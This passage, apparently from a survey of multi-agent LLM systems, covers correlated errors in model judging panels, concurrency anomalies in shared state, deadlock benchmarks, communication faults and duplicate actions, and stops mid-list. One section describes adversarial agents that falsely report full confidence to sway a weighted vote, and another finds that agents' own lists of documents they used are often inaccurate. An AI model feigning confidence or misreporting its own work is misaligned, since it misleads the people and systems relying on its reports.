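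Researchers have since measured how much language models' errors overlap. One convenient measure is the effective number of voters. If the average correlation between voters' errors is *ρ*, then *N* voters are worth about

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 in a panel of nine model judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 cases, where independence predicts fewer than one. As *N* grows, the formula approaches 1/*ρ*, so even an unlimited supply of judges this similar would be worth fewer than three votes.

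He and Yu warn against relying on such averages when choosing a quorum. Two panels can have the same error rates and the same correlation between every pair of judges, yet differ greatly in how often most of the judges fail at once. Estimating *e* requires counting how many agents were wrong on each case.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested models on multiple-choice legal questions, shows how shared errors weaken majority voting. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select it.

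Better models alone may not prevent agents from agreeing on wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Models agreed more often when they shared a developer or base architecture, and also when they were more accurate. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of their remaining mistakes may be common to all of them.

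### What reduces shared errors

The obvious remedy is to combine models from different developers. How much this helps depends on two quantities, which Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between these errors is *ρ*, they both accept a false claim with probability

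*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

A pair of more accurate models can be safer than a pair whose errors are less correlated. Suppose two models each accept 25% of false claims, and the correlation between their errors, *ρ*, is 0.36. Both models then accept the same 13% of false claims. Reducing *ρ* to 0.26 lowers this to 11.1%, while keeping *ρ* at 0.36 and reducing each model's error rate to 20% lowers it to 9.8%.

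Gorbett and colleagues found that model variety alone did little to reduce shared false acceptance. They tested fifteen open-weight models from five families, using classifiers that detect whether a model treats a claim as true from its activations. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared false acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of classifier, the rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

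Choosing models for measured differences in behaviour works somewhat better than choosing by family name. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared the 200 most diverse teams with equally capable ones. The diverse teams gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, though often by less than one per 100 questions. The largest gain was on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, where they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also gave 1.2 fewer correct answers and left 5.5 more questions unanswered. In He and Yu's terms, diversity lowered *e* and raised *u*, because the models made the same mistake less often and split the vote instead. This trade-off suits a team that approves database deletions, but not one that must always reply.

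In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) report the most favourable result for diverse teams. They tested reviewers on synthetic requests to change cloud infrastructure, some of them unsafe. An agent that reviewed its own proposal approved 18.5% of the unsafe requests. A quorum of agents running one model approved 21.0%, so the extra votes brought no improvement, though the comparison may not be entirely fair because the quorum used a small, fast model. A quorum with different models and specialist roles, such as security auditor and backup reviewer, approved 0.3%.

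Besides using diverse agents, that system let certain specialists veto a request and gave more weight to agents with better records. The rate of unsafe approvals rose from 0.3% to 3.7% without the vetoes, and to 14.8% when every agent had the same generic role. The test contained only 120 unsafe scenarios, each run five times, so 0.3% is about two approvals. He and Yu also wrote the templates and checked the labels themselves. When they simulated perfectly correlated errors, unsafe approvals reached 8.4%. The experiment is good evidence that specialist roles can help, but it doesn't justify expecting a 0.3% rate elsewhere.

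Different models can still make the same mistake if they read the same evidence. Five reviewer models from five companies may all approve deleting a backup if the only inventory they can see is out of date. Giving some of them another source is likely to help more than adding a model from a sixth company. The reviewers should also judge separately, because messages repeated among them can create a false consensus.

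Confidence weighting is meant to give more influence to the agents that are probably right. It fails badly if agents report their own confidence and some of them lie. Lee and colleagues tested Zheng and colleagues' weighting scheme with adversaries that gave a weak model's answers and always claimed a confidence of 1.0. On problems from a 2025 maths competition, with four honest GPT-5.6 Sol agents and three adversaries, the honest agents' accuracy fell from 100% to 10%. When each agent instead scored the replies it received and ignored the senders' stated confidence, accuracy fell only to 93%.

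Receiver scoring and the trimming of extreme numbers are both forms of robust aggregation, which limits the influence of suspicious replies. Trimming helps when the outliers come from lying agents, but in a common-mode failure the outlier may be the only agent that is right. Receiver scoring avoids this problem if the receiver can recognise a correct argument. Lee and colleagues note that an overconfident agent may discard its peers' correct answers and keep its own wrong one. Results on competition maths probably also overstate how well the method works elsewhere, because a strong model can check a solution much more easily than it can check whether a firewall change suits a particular company.

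Outside verification deals with shared errors more directly, because the check does not depend on another opinion from a similar model. A test suite, for example, can reject a code change no matter how many agents approve it. However, these checks don't cover every error. In He and Yu's comparison, a conventional policy engine that blocked requests according to fixed rules let through 34.7% of the unsafe ones. Its rules could catch a forbidden type of command, but not a permitted command that was dangerous in the circumstances. Rules and reviewers tend to miss different things, so it makes sense to require approval from both.

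When no mechanical check exists, an auditor can examine the reasons behind the votes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) recommends this because counting votes favors a common mistake over a correct minority argument. An auditor that is also a language model may make the same mistake.

### Measuring the budgets

In the earlier example, *e* = 3 and *u* = 2 were assumptions. In a real system, they depend on the models, prompts, tools and evidence, and on the kind of request. He and Yu propose estimating them from test cases with known answers. The tester counts how many agents approve each invalid request and how many votes are unusable for each valid one. The tester then sets the budgets *e* and *u* from the upper end of these counts, adding a margin to account for the sample size.

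If a team approves none of 300 invalid requests, its true rate of unsafe approvals could still be about 1%. He and Yu say that a few hundred examples cannot support a claim of one unsafe approval in a million. A low average failure rate on routine requests also does not show that the team can resist an attacker who looks for the unusual requests on which its agents fail together.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check for shared errors when the correct answers are unknown. They show two models a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. The check gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because it misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. It can detect fewer shared errors in models that are better at avoiding contradictions.

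Measured budgets also go out of date. He and Yu suggest they should expire after about 30 days, or immediately if anyone changes a model, a tool's interface or the documents the agents search. Because a provider may update a hosted model without notice, He and Yu also recommend continuously running a set of known test cases. Once the budgets expire, the system should pass requests to a person or raise the quorum to *N* − *f*. In the ten-agent example, that quorum is nine approvals, so if the Byzantine agent withholds its vote, one mistaken rejection would block a good request.

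## Stale reads and lost updates in shared state

An agent can judge a request correctly and still approve the wrong thing if the evidence changes while it is working. Agents that edit the same files, records or plans run this risk constantly. In a stale read, an agent acts on a value that has changed since the agent read it. In a lost update, one writer silently overwrites another's change. Databases have had defences against both since the 1970s, but they rely on each transaction reading and writing within milliseconds.

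### Read, generate, write

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) divides an agent's operation into three phases. In the read phase, the agent reads values from shared state and the list of currently available tools. In the generation phase, the model generates what to write and selects which tool to call. In the write phase, software commits the result to shared state. Unless the system prevents it, other agents can change any part of shared state during the generation phase.

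Khan gives a hypothetical example from travel booking. A flight agent reads that the trip starts on 14 June and spends several seconds drafting the reservation. Meanwhile, the user moves the trip to 21 June through another agent. The flight agent then books a flight for the 14th, so the traveller has a ticket for the wrong day even though no component malfunctioned.

Long generation makes this much more likely. Suppose other agents change a value once every ten minutes on average, at random moments. The probability of at least one change within *t* seconds is 1 − exp(−*t*/600). The value therefore changes during a 10-millisecond database transaction about 0.002% of the time, and during a 60-second generation about 9.5% of the time. If the agent relies on ten such values that change independently, the probability that at least one changes during the generation is 63%. Relying on ten values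 is not unusual. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, point out that agents search entire code repositories and list every service in a cluster before they start work.

### Five anomalies

Khan calls the flight example stale generation, which occurs when agent A reads a value at time *r* and writes its result at time *w*, and another agent writes a different value to the same place between *r* and *w*. The definition compares only the values, so it also includes changes that don't affect A's decision, such as a reworded task description.

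A phantom tool is one that disappears during generation. Suppose an agent finds a refund tool in its list and spends forty seconds drafting a refund. If an administrator removes the tool in the meantime, the agent calls a tool that no longer exists. Khan notes that classical database theory does not cover this case because it treats the set of available operations as fixed.

A causal cascade starts when somebody cancels an operation whose output other agents have already used. For example, a planner writes a plan, an executor reads it and commits a result, and a supervisor then retracts the plan. If the executor's result stays in place, it and anything other agents have built on it depend on a retracted plan. Khan ran this sequence with live models, and an unprotected system kept the executor's result in all 120 sessions where the supervisor retracted the plan. Software can prevent this by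 recording whose output each agent used and cancelling the dependent work too, but it cannot recall an email that the executor has already sent.

Tool calls can take effect out of order within a single agent's turn. Khan gave models five tools for launching a service: create a database, migrate it, load reference data, build a search index and switch on live traffic. In all 30 runs, GPT-4o mini requested several of these at once. It listed them in the right order, but LangGraph, a popular agent framework, starts such calls together, and each takes effect when it finishes. In 22 runs the effects came out of order, and live traffic could reach a database that did not exist yet.

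Khan simulated the tools' delays, so 22 out of 30 is not a real-world rate. The mechanism is real but hard to spot, because LangGraph returns the results in the order the model requested them, so the transcript looks correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 requested one tool at a time and never triggered the problem.

The fifth anomaly, split view, requires more than one copy of the shared state. If a backup copy lags a few seconds behind the main one, two agents can read the same record at the same moment and get different values. Reading only from the main copy avoids this.

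Khan arranges the other four anomalies into consistency levels. L0 permits all four, and each level from L1 to L4 rules out one more, in the order stale generation, causal cascades, reordering and phantom tools. This order is a matter of convenience. Khan counts 23 other equally valid orders, and a team whose agents make payments might prefer to rule out reordering first. The levels are useful mainly for stating which guarantees a system lacks. Khan informally placed three recent research systems on the scale, and none reached L4.

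### How often they happen

Khan measured stale generation in GPT-4o agents on three workloads, with 100 sessions each. It occurred in 1% of sessions when a planner finished before an executor started, in 35% when three agents handled a ticket in a pipeline, and in 100% when an editor and a reviewer both read a document before either wrote to it. Khan designed the first workload to suppress stale generation and the last to guarantee it, so only the 35% rate was not determined in advance, and it comes from one pipeline.

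Stale generation depends mainly on whether agents share state they can edit. Khan built six workflows modelled on public framework examples. In one of them, a planner, an executor and a monitor edited a common workspace, and 90 of its 100 sessions had stale generation. The other five workflows had none in 500 sessions. Khan's detector also found none in 600 recorded traces from other people's multi-agent systems, few of which let agents read and then change the same state. This is evidence against treating most recorded coordination failures as concurrency faults, although Khan's software could parse only those 600 of the 1,242 traces in the collection.

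Even a genuine stale read may be harmless. Khan reran agents with the fresh value instead of the stale one to see whether their decisions changed. The reviewer's decision changed in all 43 cases, and the ticket engineer's changed in 18 of 33. The editor's decision didn't change in any of its 100 cases, because the editor wrote its text without relying on what it had read. The reviewer and editor were both in the workload with the 100% rate, so only 43 of the 143 stale reads there changed a decision.

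Lost updates are easier to find in deployed software. An open bug report for deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, describes a to-do list that is visible to users during a run but disappears when it ends. Khan reproduced the bug. The application runs on LangGraph, where by default each write to a field replaces the previous value. A later step sent an empty value for the to-do list, which erased the items that earlier steps had added. This can happen even when no two steps run at the same time. A rule that merges old and new values preserved the list, but it clashed with another component that declared the same field differently.

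Khan found a second case in Letta, a system in which several agents can share a block of memory. In each of six rounds, four agents were asked at the same time to add a step to a shared plan, and 18 of the 24 additions were lost. Khan classes both cases as L0 lost updates and has not yet found stale generation, in the strict sense, in a deployed framework. LangGraph and Letta both refresh the state an agent sees when it generates, so there is little chance for that state to be stale.

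### When agents choose their own work

Mieczkowski and colleagues measured how much such conflicts reduce a whole team's performance. They gave teams of one to five agents three coding projects: a maths library, an analysis of sales data and a program for drawing vector graphics. All the agents in a team ran the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each project had twenty subtasks, each requiring one Python function in its own file.

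Each project had three versions. In the most parallel version, 18 of the subtasks were independent of each other. In the mixed version, 10 subtasks formed a chain in which each needed the one before it, and in the most serial version the chain had 16 subtasks. Mieczkowski and colleagues ran each combination five times.

Even perfect coordination cannot speed up a chain. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, says that if a fraction *p* of the work can run in parallel, *s* agents can finish at most

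1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast as one. Mieczkowski and colleagues set *p* at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 for the three versions, so a team of five could be at most 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times as fast.

In the first experiment, a program assigned the subtasks in advance and gave each chain to a single agent. In the second, the agents claimed subtasks themselves from a common list. The median speedup was 1.36 with pre-assigned work and 0.88 with self-assigned work, so the typical self-assigning team was slower than one agent working alone. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19.

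Self-assigning agents edited the same files, overwrote work a teammate had finished in an earlier round, and tried to write functions before their prerequisites existed. In one run, three agents claimed the same number-formatting function in the first round. One planned to show two decimal places and another three. The teams also exchanged many more messages and had more rounds in which they finished nothing.

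The software had a lock that let only one agent write to a file at a time. Such a lock prevents simultaneous writes, but the second agent can still wait its turn and then write code it planned before the first agent's change.

One clear advantage of self-assignment was that it reduced delays from stragglers, the slowest agents in each round. A round lasted until its slowest agent finished. The median gap between the slowest agent and the average was 2.64 seconds with pre-assigned work and 1.42 seconds with self-assigned work. Mieczkowski and colleagues attribute the difference to fast agents picking up subtasks that would otherwise have waited for a slow agent.

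Neither arrangement helped much when the work was mostly serial. On those projects, teams with pre-assigned work used on average 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent, with a speedup of 1.13.

The comparison probably makes the self-assigning teams look better than they were. Mieczkowski and colleagues repeated runs that hit the limit on rounds and excluded any that still failed to finish. All 91 repeats came from self-assigning teams. But the pre-assigned teams had an unusually good plan, because the program that made it had every dependency in advance. An orchestrator that has to discover the dependencies during the task would probably do worse.

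### Two large coding projects

Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, ran into similar problems on a larger scale. As Lin recounts in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, its engineers first let agents of equal status claim tasks through a shared file with a lock. Agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and some changed the file without taking the lock. Even when locking worked, twenty agents did only as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

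Cursor then let agents read freely but rejected a write if the state had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but with no agent in charge, they avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. Splitting the agents into planners, who created tasks, and workers, who finished them, worked. Hundreds of workers could then add code to the same branch with few conflicts. Cursor also tried an integrator agent to resolve conflicts, but dropped it because it caused more bottlenecks than it removed.

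In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes a project at Anthropic in which sixteen agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file to a folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system git forced the second to choose another. This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests to fix.

Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is effectively one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so having sixteen of them did not help. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and only the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the agent knew to look among its own share of the files, so different agents could work on different bugs.

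In both projects, dividing the work better helped more than protecting shared state more strictly. But neither account is a controlled experiment, and Lin thinks the prompts mattered more than the models or the software around them.

### What the remedies cost

Dividing the work does not prevent every conflict. Lyu and colleagues ran two agents on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs software services. Agent A had to repair every service running a faulty version. Agent B had to create a canary, a trial copy of a service that later receives a small share of the traffic. The canary had to use whatever version the original ran.

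Agent A listed the services before the canary existed, and agent B read the original's version before agent A repaired it. Both reported success, but the canary still had the faulty version. These stale reads caused the failure. Giving each agent its own objects to write to would not have prevented it, because the agents never wrote to the same object.

If either agent had finished before the other started, the canary would have ended up with the good version. Database engineers call a run serializable if its outcome matches what would have happened had the participants taken turns in some order. Taking turns meets this condition by definition, but it took 50.2 seconds in the canary case. The remedies are meant to achieve the same result faster.

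With locks, an agent reserves everything it reads or writes until it finishes. In the canary case, the agents soon deadlocked, each holding something the other needed, so the software cancelled and restarted agent B. The run took 53.1 seconds, slightly longer than when the agents took turns.

Optimistic checks let agents work without waiting for each other. Before accepting an agent's work, the software checks whether anything the agent read has changed. If so, it discards the work and restarts the agent. Agent B lost about 32 seconds of work this way, and the run took 63.7 seconds. *Position* (2026), which urges developers of agent systems to prioritize concurrency control, suggests that software might instead interrupt a model mid-generation, before it finishes an answer that is already out of date.

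CoAgent, Lyu and colleagues' own system, leaves the repair to the agent. The software ranks the agents when they start. If a higher-ranked agent changes something a lower-ranked one has read, the software adds a notice to the lower-ranked agent's context. That agent decides whether the change matters and redoes only the affected steps. Agent B corrected only the canary's version field, and the run took 32.8 seconds. The software sends notices only down the ranking, because otherwise two agents could keep invalidating each other's work forever.

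When writes still arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes them with a reverse action that each tool prepares before it runs, then reapplies them. An action without a reverse, such as a payment, must wait until every higher-ranked agent has finished.

The table gives averages over ten such pairs of tasks, with ten trials per pair and method. Speeds are relative to taking turns.

| Method | Speed | Main cost |
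|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5× | Only 13% of trials ended correctly |
| Locks | 1.04× | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic checks | 0.93× | 0.95 restarts per trial and 1.83 times the tokens |
| Repair by the agent (CoAgent) | 1.4× | 1.15 times the tokens; an agent misjudged a notice in 5% of trials |

Lyu and colleagues built each pair to make the agents collide, so these figures show the overhead under heavy conflict. The 5% matters because CoAgent's proof of serializability assumes that agents respond correctly to every notice. Locks and optimistic checks do not depend on an agent's judgment in this way.

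Khan's measurements suggest much lower overhead for the older methods. Locks raised the cost of the ticket pipeline by 62% with GPT-4o and 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but added almost no cost on the other two workloads. Optimistic checks combined with snapshots increased token use by about 8% on one workload and added no clear overhead on the others.

The two sets of results are compatible, because the overhead of an optimistic check depends on how often it fails. When Khan had up to sixteen agents compete for the same values, token use rose with the failure rate, from about 11% higher at a failure rate of 10% to nearly double at 90%. Khan's low figures also leave out some lost work. In the workload with an editor and a reviewer, both methods prevented stale writes by rejecting the reviewer's contribution in every session.

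A snapshot is a frozen copy of the shared state, so an agent that reads from one never sees a half-finished change. A snapshot alone does not prevent stale generation, because the shared state can change while the model generates. In the flight example, the snapshot would still give the date as 14 June. The software also has to check for changes before it accepts the result. Khan's snapshot system skipped this check for agents that only read, and stale generation remained in 3% of ticket sessions. In those sessions, one agent read an old version of the ticket and passed along its decision without writing to shared state.

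The number of restarts also depends on what the check looks for. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) compares rules that reject a write if anything has changed, if anything the agent read has changed, or only if a particular condition no longer holds. For the flight agent, the condition could be that the trip still starts on 14 June, so a new phone number for the hotel would not cause a restart. The disadvantage of using conditions is that somebody has to think of every one that matters.

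*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that orchestrators track what each task reads and writes, but leaves open how detailed those records should be. If the orchestrator records reads by file, two agents that use different functions in the same file may appear to conflict when they do not. Recording reads by function avoids this but requires more detailed tracking.

Carlini's agents instead each worked on a separate copy and merged their changes later. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them. Lyu and colleagues object that git compares only lines of text, so two changes can merge cleanly and produce code that does not compile. The method also can't be used on a live cluster or a production database, because nobody can copy one for each agent and merge the copies afterwards.

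### Finding out what an agent has read

Detecting stale reads requires knowing what each agent has read. The simplest way to find out is to ask the agent, and *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) tested how well that works. At every step, GPT-4o mini agents listed which of several shared documents they had used. Khan then had a sample of 400 items judged against a fixed set of rules. According to a model judge, 32% of the listed documents had played no part in the agents' work. A human annotator put the figure at 49%.

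When an agent lists the documents it used, it generates plausible text that is not tied to a record of what it requested or relied on. A check for stale reads that depends on this list can cause needless restarts if the list includes documents the agent did not use, and can let a stale write through if the list omits one it did use.

S-Bus instead keeps the record on the server, which logs the version it sends whenever an agent requests a document. When the agent later tries to write, the server compares the log with the current versions and rejects the write if another document the agent read has changed. Khan tested this with teams of four agents that planned data pipelines. Without the check, 590 of 639 writes followed an outdated read, compared with none of 638 with it. The workload made conflicts almost certain, and Khan did not measure whether the stale writes led to worse plans.

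A log of requests doesn't capture every use of a shared document, because agents also rely on text already in their context. In one experiment, 73.9% of the agents' references to shared documents had no matching request in the same step. Keeping the log for the whole session closed nearly all of this gap, since the agents had usually requested those documents earlier. Even then, the log records only that the server delivered a document, not whether the agent used it.

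Fetching the new version of a document does not correct an answer the model has already written from the old one. Khan tested software that detected when an agent was relying on an old document and fetched the new version, but did not make the model write its answer again. The log was then up to date, but the final state was just as corrupt as with no check at all.

Preserving every contribution can also do harm. When several agents wrote to one shared document, S-Bus kept all their contributions, and the document contradicted itself in every trial. When agents overwrote each other's work instead, the document contradicted itself in 85.6% of trials, presumably because some contradictions disappeared along with the lost work. Khan therefore recommends S-Bus only where each agent writes to its own document.

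An alternative is to tell agents when their copy of a document goes out of date. Parakhin (2026), in *Token Coherence*, adapts a method called MESI from computer processors, whose cores keep private copies of the same memory. Each agent's copy of a document is in one of four states:

- **Modified:** the agent has changed the document and holds the only valid copy.
- **Exclusive:** the agent holds the only copy and has not changed it.
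- **Shared:** several agents may hold the same valid copy.
- **Invalid:** another agent has changed the document, so this copy is out of date.

When one agent changes a document, the software marks the other agents' copies invalid, and those agents fetch the new text only when they need it. Another rule limits how many steps an agent can take with an outdated copy.

Parakhin mainly aims to save tokens. Sending an 8,192-token plan to five agents at each of fifty steps takes about two million tokens, even if the plan hardly changes. In simulations, marking copies invalid cut token use by 95% when the number of writes was 5% of the number of steps, and by 84% when it was 50%. Those savings are relative to resending everything, so a system whose agents already fetch documents on request would gain less.

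A processor core will not use an invalid copy, but an agent can still draw on an outdated one. As Lyu and colleagues point out, an agent's context normally only grows, so the old text remains there after the new version arrives.

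## Deadlock, late messages and repeated actions

Locks can cause a deadlock, in which agents wait for each other forever unless something intervenes. This happened in Lyu and colleagues' canary test.

In the standard illustration of deadlock, which Edsger Dijkstra devised in 1965, five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat and puts them down only after eating. If all five pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, no forks remain, and each philosopher waits forever for the neighbour on the right to put one down.

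A deadlock needs four conditions at once. Only one agent can use a resource at a time, agents keep what they hold while waiting for more, nobody can take a resource from its holder, and the agents are waiting for each other in a circle. Removing any one of these conditions prevents deadlock, and the two classical solutions both break the circle.

One way to prevent this deadlock is to number the forks from 1 to 5 and have every philosopher pick up the lower-numbered of the two adjacent forks first. Anyone holding one fork can then only be waiting for a higher-numbered one. A deadlock would require a circle of waiting philosophers, but the fork numbers can't keep rising around a circle and return to where they started. A fixed order is harder for agents to follow because they often discover what they need as they go. A coding agent that has locked file 7 and then finds it needs file 3 has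 to release file 7 and start again.

The other solution is to break the symmetry, for example by having one philosopher reach right first while the others reach left. Telling everyone to give up after a minute does not work, because all five put their forks down together, pick them up together and get stuck again. This is a livelock, in which agents keep acting but make no progress.

### Why identical agents choose alike

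Agents need some difference between them to break symmetry, and copies of one model with the same prompt may have none. If they are deterministic and see the same situation, they make the same move, which leaves them in the same situation again. *LoopBench* (2025), a test in which agents on a ring each try to choose a different colour from their neighbours, excludes deterministic greedy algorithms from its comparison because they provably fail at this task.

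Randomness helps, but Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, show that it has a limit. If *N* agents choose independently from the same probability distribution over *K* targets, the chance that they all choose different targets is at most

(1 − 1/*K*)(1 − 2/*K*) … (1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*).

With eight targets, this limit is 87.5% for two agents and 20.5% for five. Agents reach it only if they spread their choices evenly, so those that favour an obvious target do worse.

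In one of Yuan and colleagues' tests, two agents had ten steps to collect eight balls, and a ball counted only if exactly one agent chose it. No pair finished when the models' sampling randomness was set to zero. Labelling one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" did not help, because the labels did not determine who should take which ball. More randomness led the agents to choose different balls on some steps, but it worsened their results in another version of the task, where both had to choose the same ball.

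Asking each agent to predict its partner's choice had a similar weakness. The predictions were right more than 90% of the time when the agents had to make the same choice, but only about 30% when they had to make different ones. When Yuan and colleagues had each agent work out a division of labour for the whole team and then take the share its role implied, success across their benchmark rose to 99.6%, from 71.1% with prediction.

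Some newer models seem to find a difference between copies without such instructions. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play one-round games without communicating. They scored the results from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best. In games that reward players for choosing differently, several open-weight models scored below −0.5, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. Copies choosing from one shared distribution could not differ that reliably, so GPT-5.6 Luna presumably based its choice on whether it was Player 1 or Player 2. The study did not test GPT-5.6 Luna in larger teams.

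### The philosophers as a benchmark

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language models on Dijkstra's problem. At each step, an agent sees its two forks and can grab the left or right one, release what it holds, or wait. A run lasts at most thirty steps. The table shows how often five agents deadlocked when they could not send messages.

| Model | All act at once | One acts at a time |
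|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 13% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |

When all agents acted at once, no model did better than random moves, although GPT-5.2's gap could be chance because each figure comes from only 20 or 30 runs. The benchmark also uses "deadlock" loosely. It counts runs that hit the time limit, and any run in which the agents hold all five forks and nobody has two, even though an agent could still release one. The 60% for Claude Opus 4.5 came from timeouts, in which agents spent about 36% of their moves waiting.

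Newer versions have replaced at least four of these models, so the rates in the table are a poor guide to current models. By September 2026, Li was testing GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on a different problem (*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, 2026).

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most.

| Change | Deadlock rate |
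|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% |
| Three rounds | 0% |
| Five rounds | 5% |
| Memory of the last three steps | 85% |
| Memory of the last five steps | 90% |
| Prompt to think about what neighbours will do | 5% |
| Prompt to wait a turn or two at times before grabbing | 0% |
| Prompt giving even- and odd-numbered agents opposite grabbing orders | 0% |
| Ten agents instead of five | 10% |

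One round of messages probably fails because the agents all announce their plans at once and cannot then settle who should give way. Hasan and BusiReddyGari call the even-and-odd rule resource ordering, but it works by breaking symmetry. Some neighbours reach for the same fork first, so one of them holds nothing and the agents cannot all hold one fork while waiting for another. The rule also produced the most meals of the three prompts, 0.733 per step, compared with 0.275 when agents sometimes waited.

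The prompt about neighbours included part of the solution, because it also advised agents to consider waiting if everyone was likely to grab at once. Its apparent success may therefore not be due to prediction alone.

The benchmark registers a circular wait only when the whole ring locks up, which is less likely with ten agents than with five. The result for ten agents therefore does not mean that larger teams are safer. In the canary test, two agents were enough to cause a lockup.

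Hasan and BusiReddyGari show that the protocol has a large effect on deadlock for one model. They conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines the outcome, but deadlock rates under a single protocol ranged from 25% to 90% across models, so the model matters too. In a real system, the software that hands out the forks could enforce the order itself, without relying on a prompt.

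### When a message does not arrive intact

Agents wait for messages as well as locks, so a lost message can also stop a team. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies communication faults by what the receiving agent sees rather than by technical cause, because one cause can look different each time. In the paper's tests, the same network delay produced a late message in 58% of runs and a timeout in 42%.

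The table lists their seven classes, with hypothetical examples in which a payment agent is waiting for the approval of an invoice.

| Class | What the payment agent sees |
|---|---|
| Timeliness | The approval arrives after the deadline |
| Availability | No approval arrives |
| Semantic integrity | The approval reads normally but names the wrong supplier |
| Completeness | The amount is missing, or the message is unreadable |
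| Multiplicity | The same approval arrives twice |
| Ordering and freshness | An old approval arrives after a newer rejection |
| Contract validity | The amount is a word where the software expects a number |

Zhou and colleagues isolated the effect of a fault by running the same task with the same model and workflow, once without the fault and once with it. They tested three models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families on 100 tasks, including website administration, software repairs and office work. Of 15,882 runs with a fault, 80% failed.

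Some of those runs would have failed even without faults, so a fairer measure counts only tasks that succeeded in the clean run. Faults made about 97% of these tasks fail when agents passed their work along a single path, and between 37% and 62%, depending on the model, when the worker's evidence also went straight to the final decision-maker. This comparison overstates the benefit of the extra path, because most faults in the main experiment targeted the handover it bypasses and none affected the extra path itself. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted both paths in a smaller test, all 18 runs failed.

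The harm from losing a message depended on whether the team could get the missing information again, and no stage of a task was always the most sensitive. The study compared the loss of three kinds of message: requests for work, observations that come back from tools, and the final handover of evidence. In website administration with a single path, every run that lost the handover failed, but between 35% and 76% of runs survived a lost observation. Among the 110 DeepSeek runs that lost an observation in this setting, 82 later fetched another table from the website, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 that did not fetch one all failed. In the software repairs and office work, no run recovered from a lost request or observation.

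Of 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, meaning the run continued with no immediate sign of trouble. The rate was 76.2% when part of a message was missing and 26.3% when its content was corrupted, but zero for a lost handover or a missed deadline. This is because an absent message eventually triggers a timeout, while an incomplete one looks like any other message.

In one silent failure, a verifier accepted a report that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The final answer was right, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence did not support it. A less strict definition of success would give a lower failure rate.

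The remedy has to match the fault, because resending a corrupted report only repeats its mistake. In a separate test with 106 failures, resending lost messages and discarding duplicates fixed 68%, and checking the evidence and fetching it again fixed the other 32%. Neither method fixed any of the failures that the other did.

### Paying twice

Resending a message is dangerous when it asks for an action. Suppose an agent tells a payment service to charge a customer $40. The service makes the charge, but its reply gets lost. The agent sees a timeout, assumes the charge failed and tries again, so the customer pays $80.

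An agent can't tell from a timeout whether its request never arrived, is still on its way, or was carried out but the reply was lost. If the request was for a payment, the agent could cause a second charge by retrying, or no charge at all by giving up.

Before retrying, an agent can check whether the action already went through, for instance by listing recent charges. Li measured how well this works in 25,930 runs with simulated services for billing, email, software deployment and similar tasks. When the reply to a completed action got lost, frontier models told to act exactly once repeated the action in 0.5% of runs. Two weaker models repeated it in 18%.

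Checking before a retry doesn't prevent duplicates if the first request is still in transit. The agent finds no charge and retries, and then both requests go through. The same frontier models duplicated the action in 56% of these runs. When the network delivered a request twice, they duplicated it in 74% of runs, because they received an ordinary success response and had no reason to check.

Li proves that no amount of checking can solve the problem of a request in transit unless the delay has a known limit. The argument compares two cases:

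1. The request has vanished. An agent that is certain to finish the job must send it again at some point.
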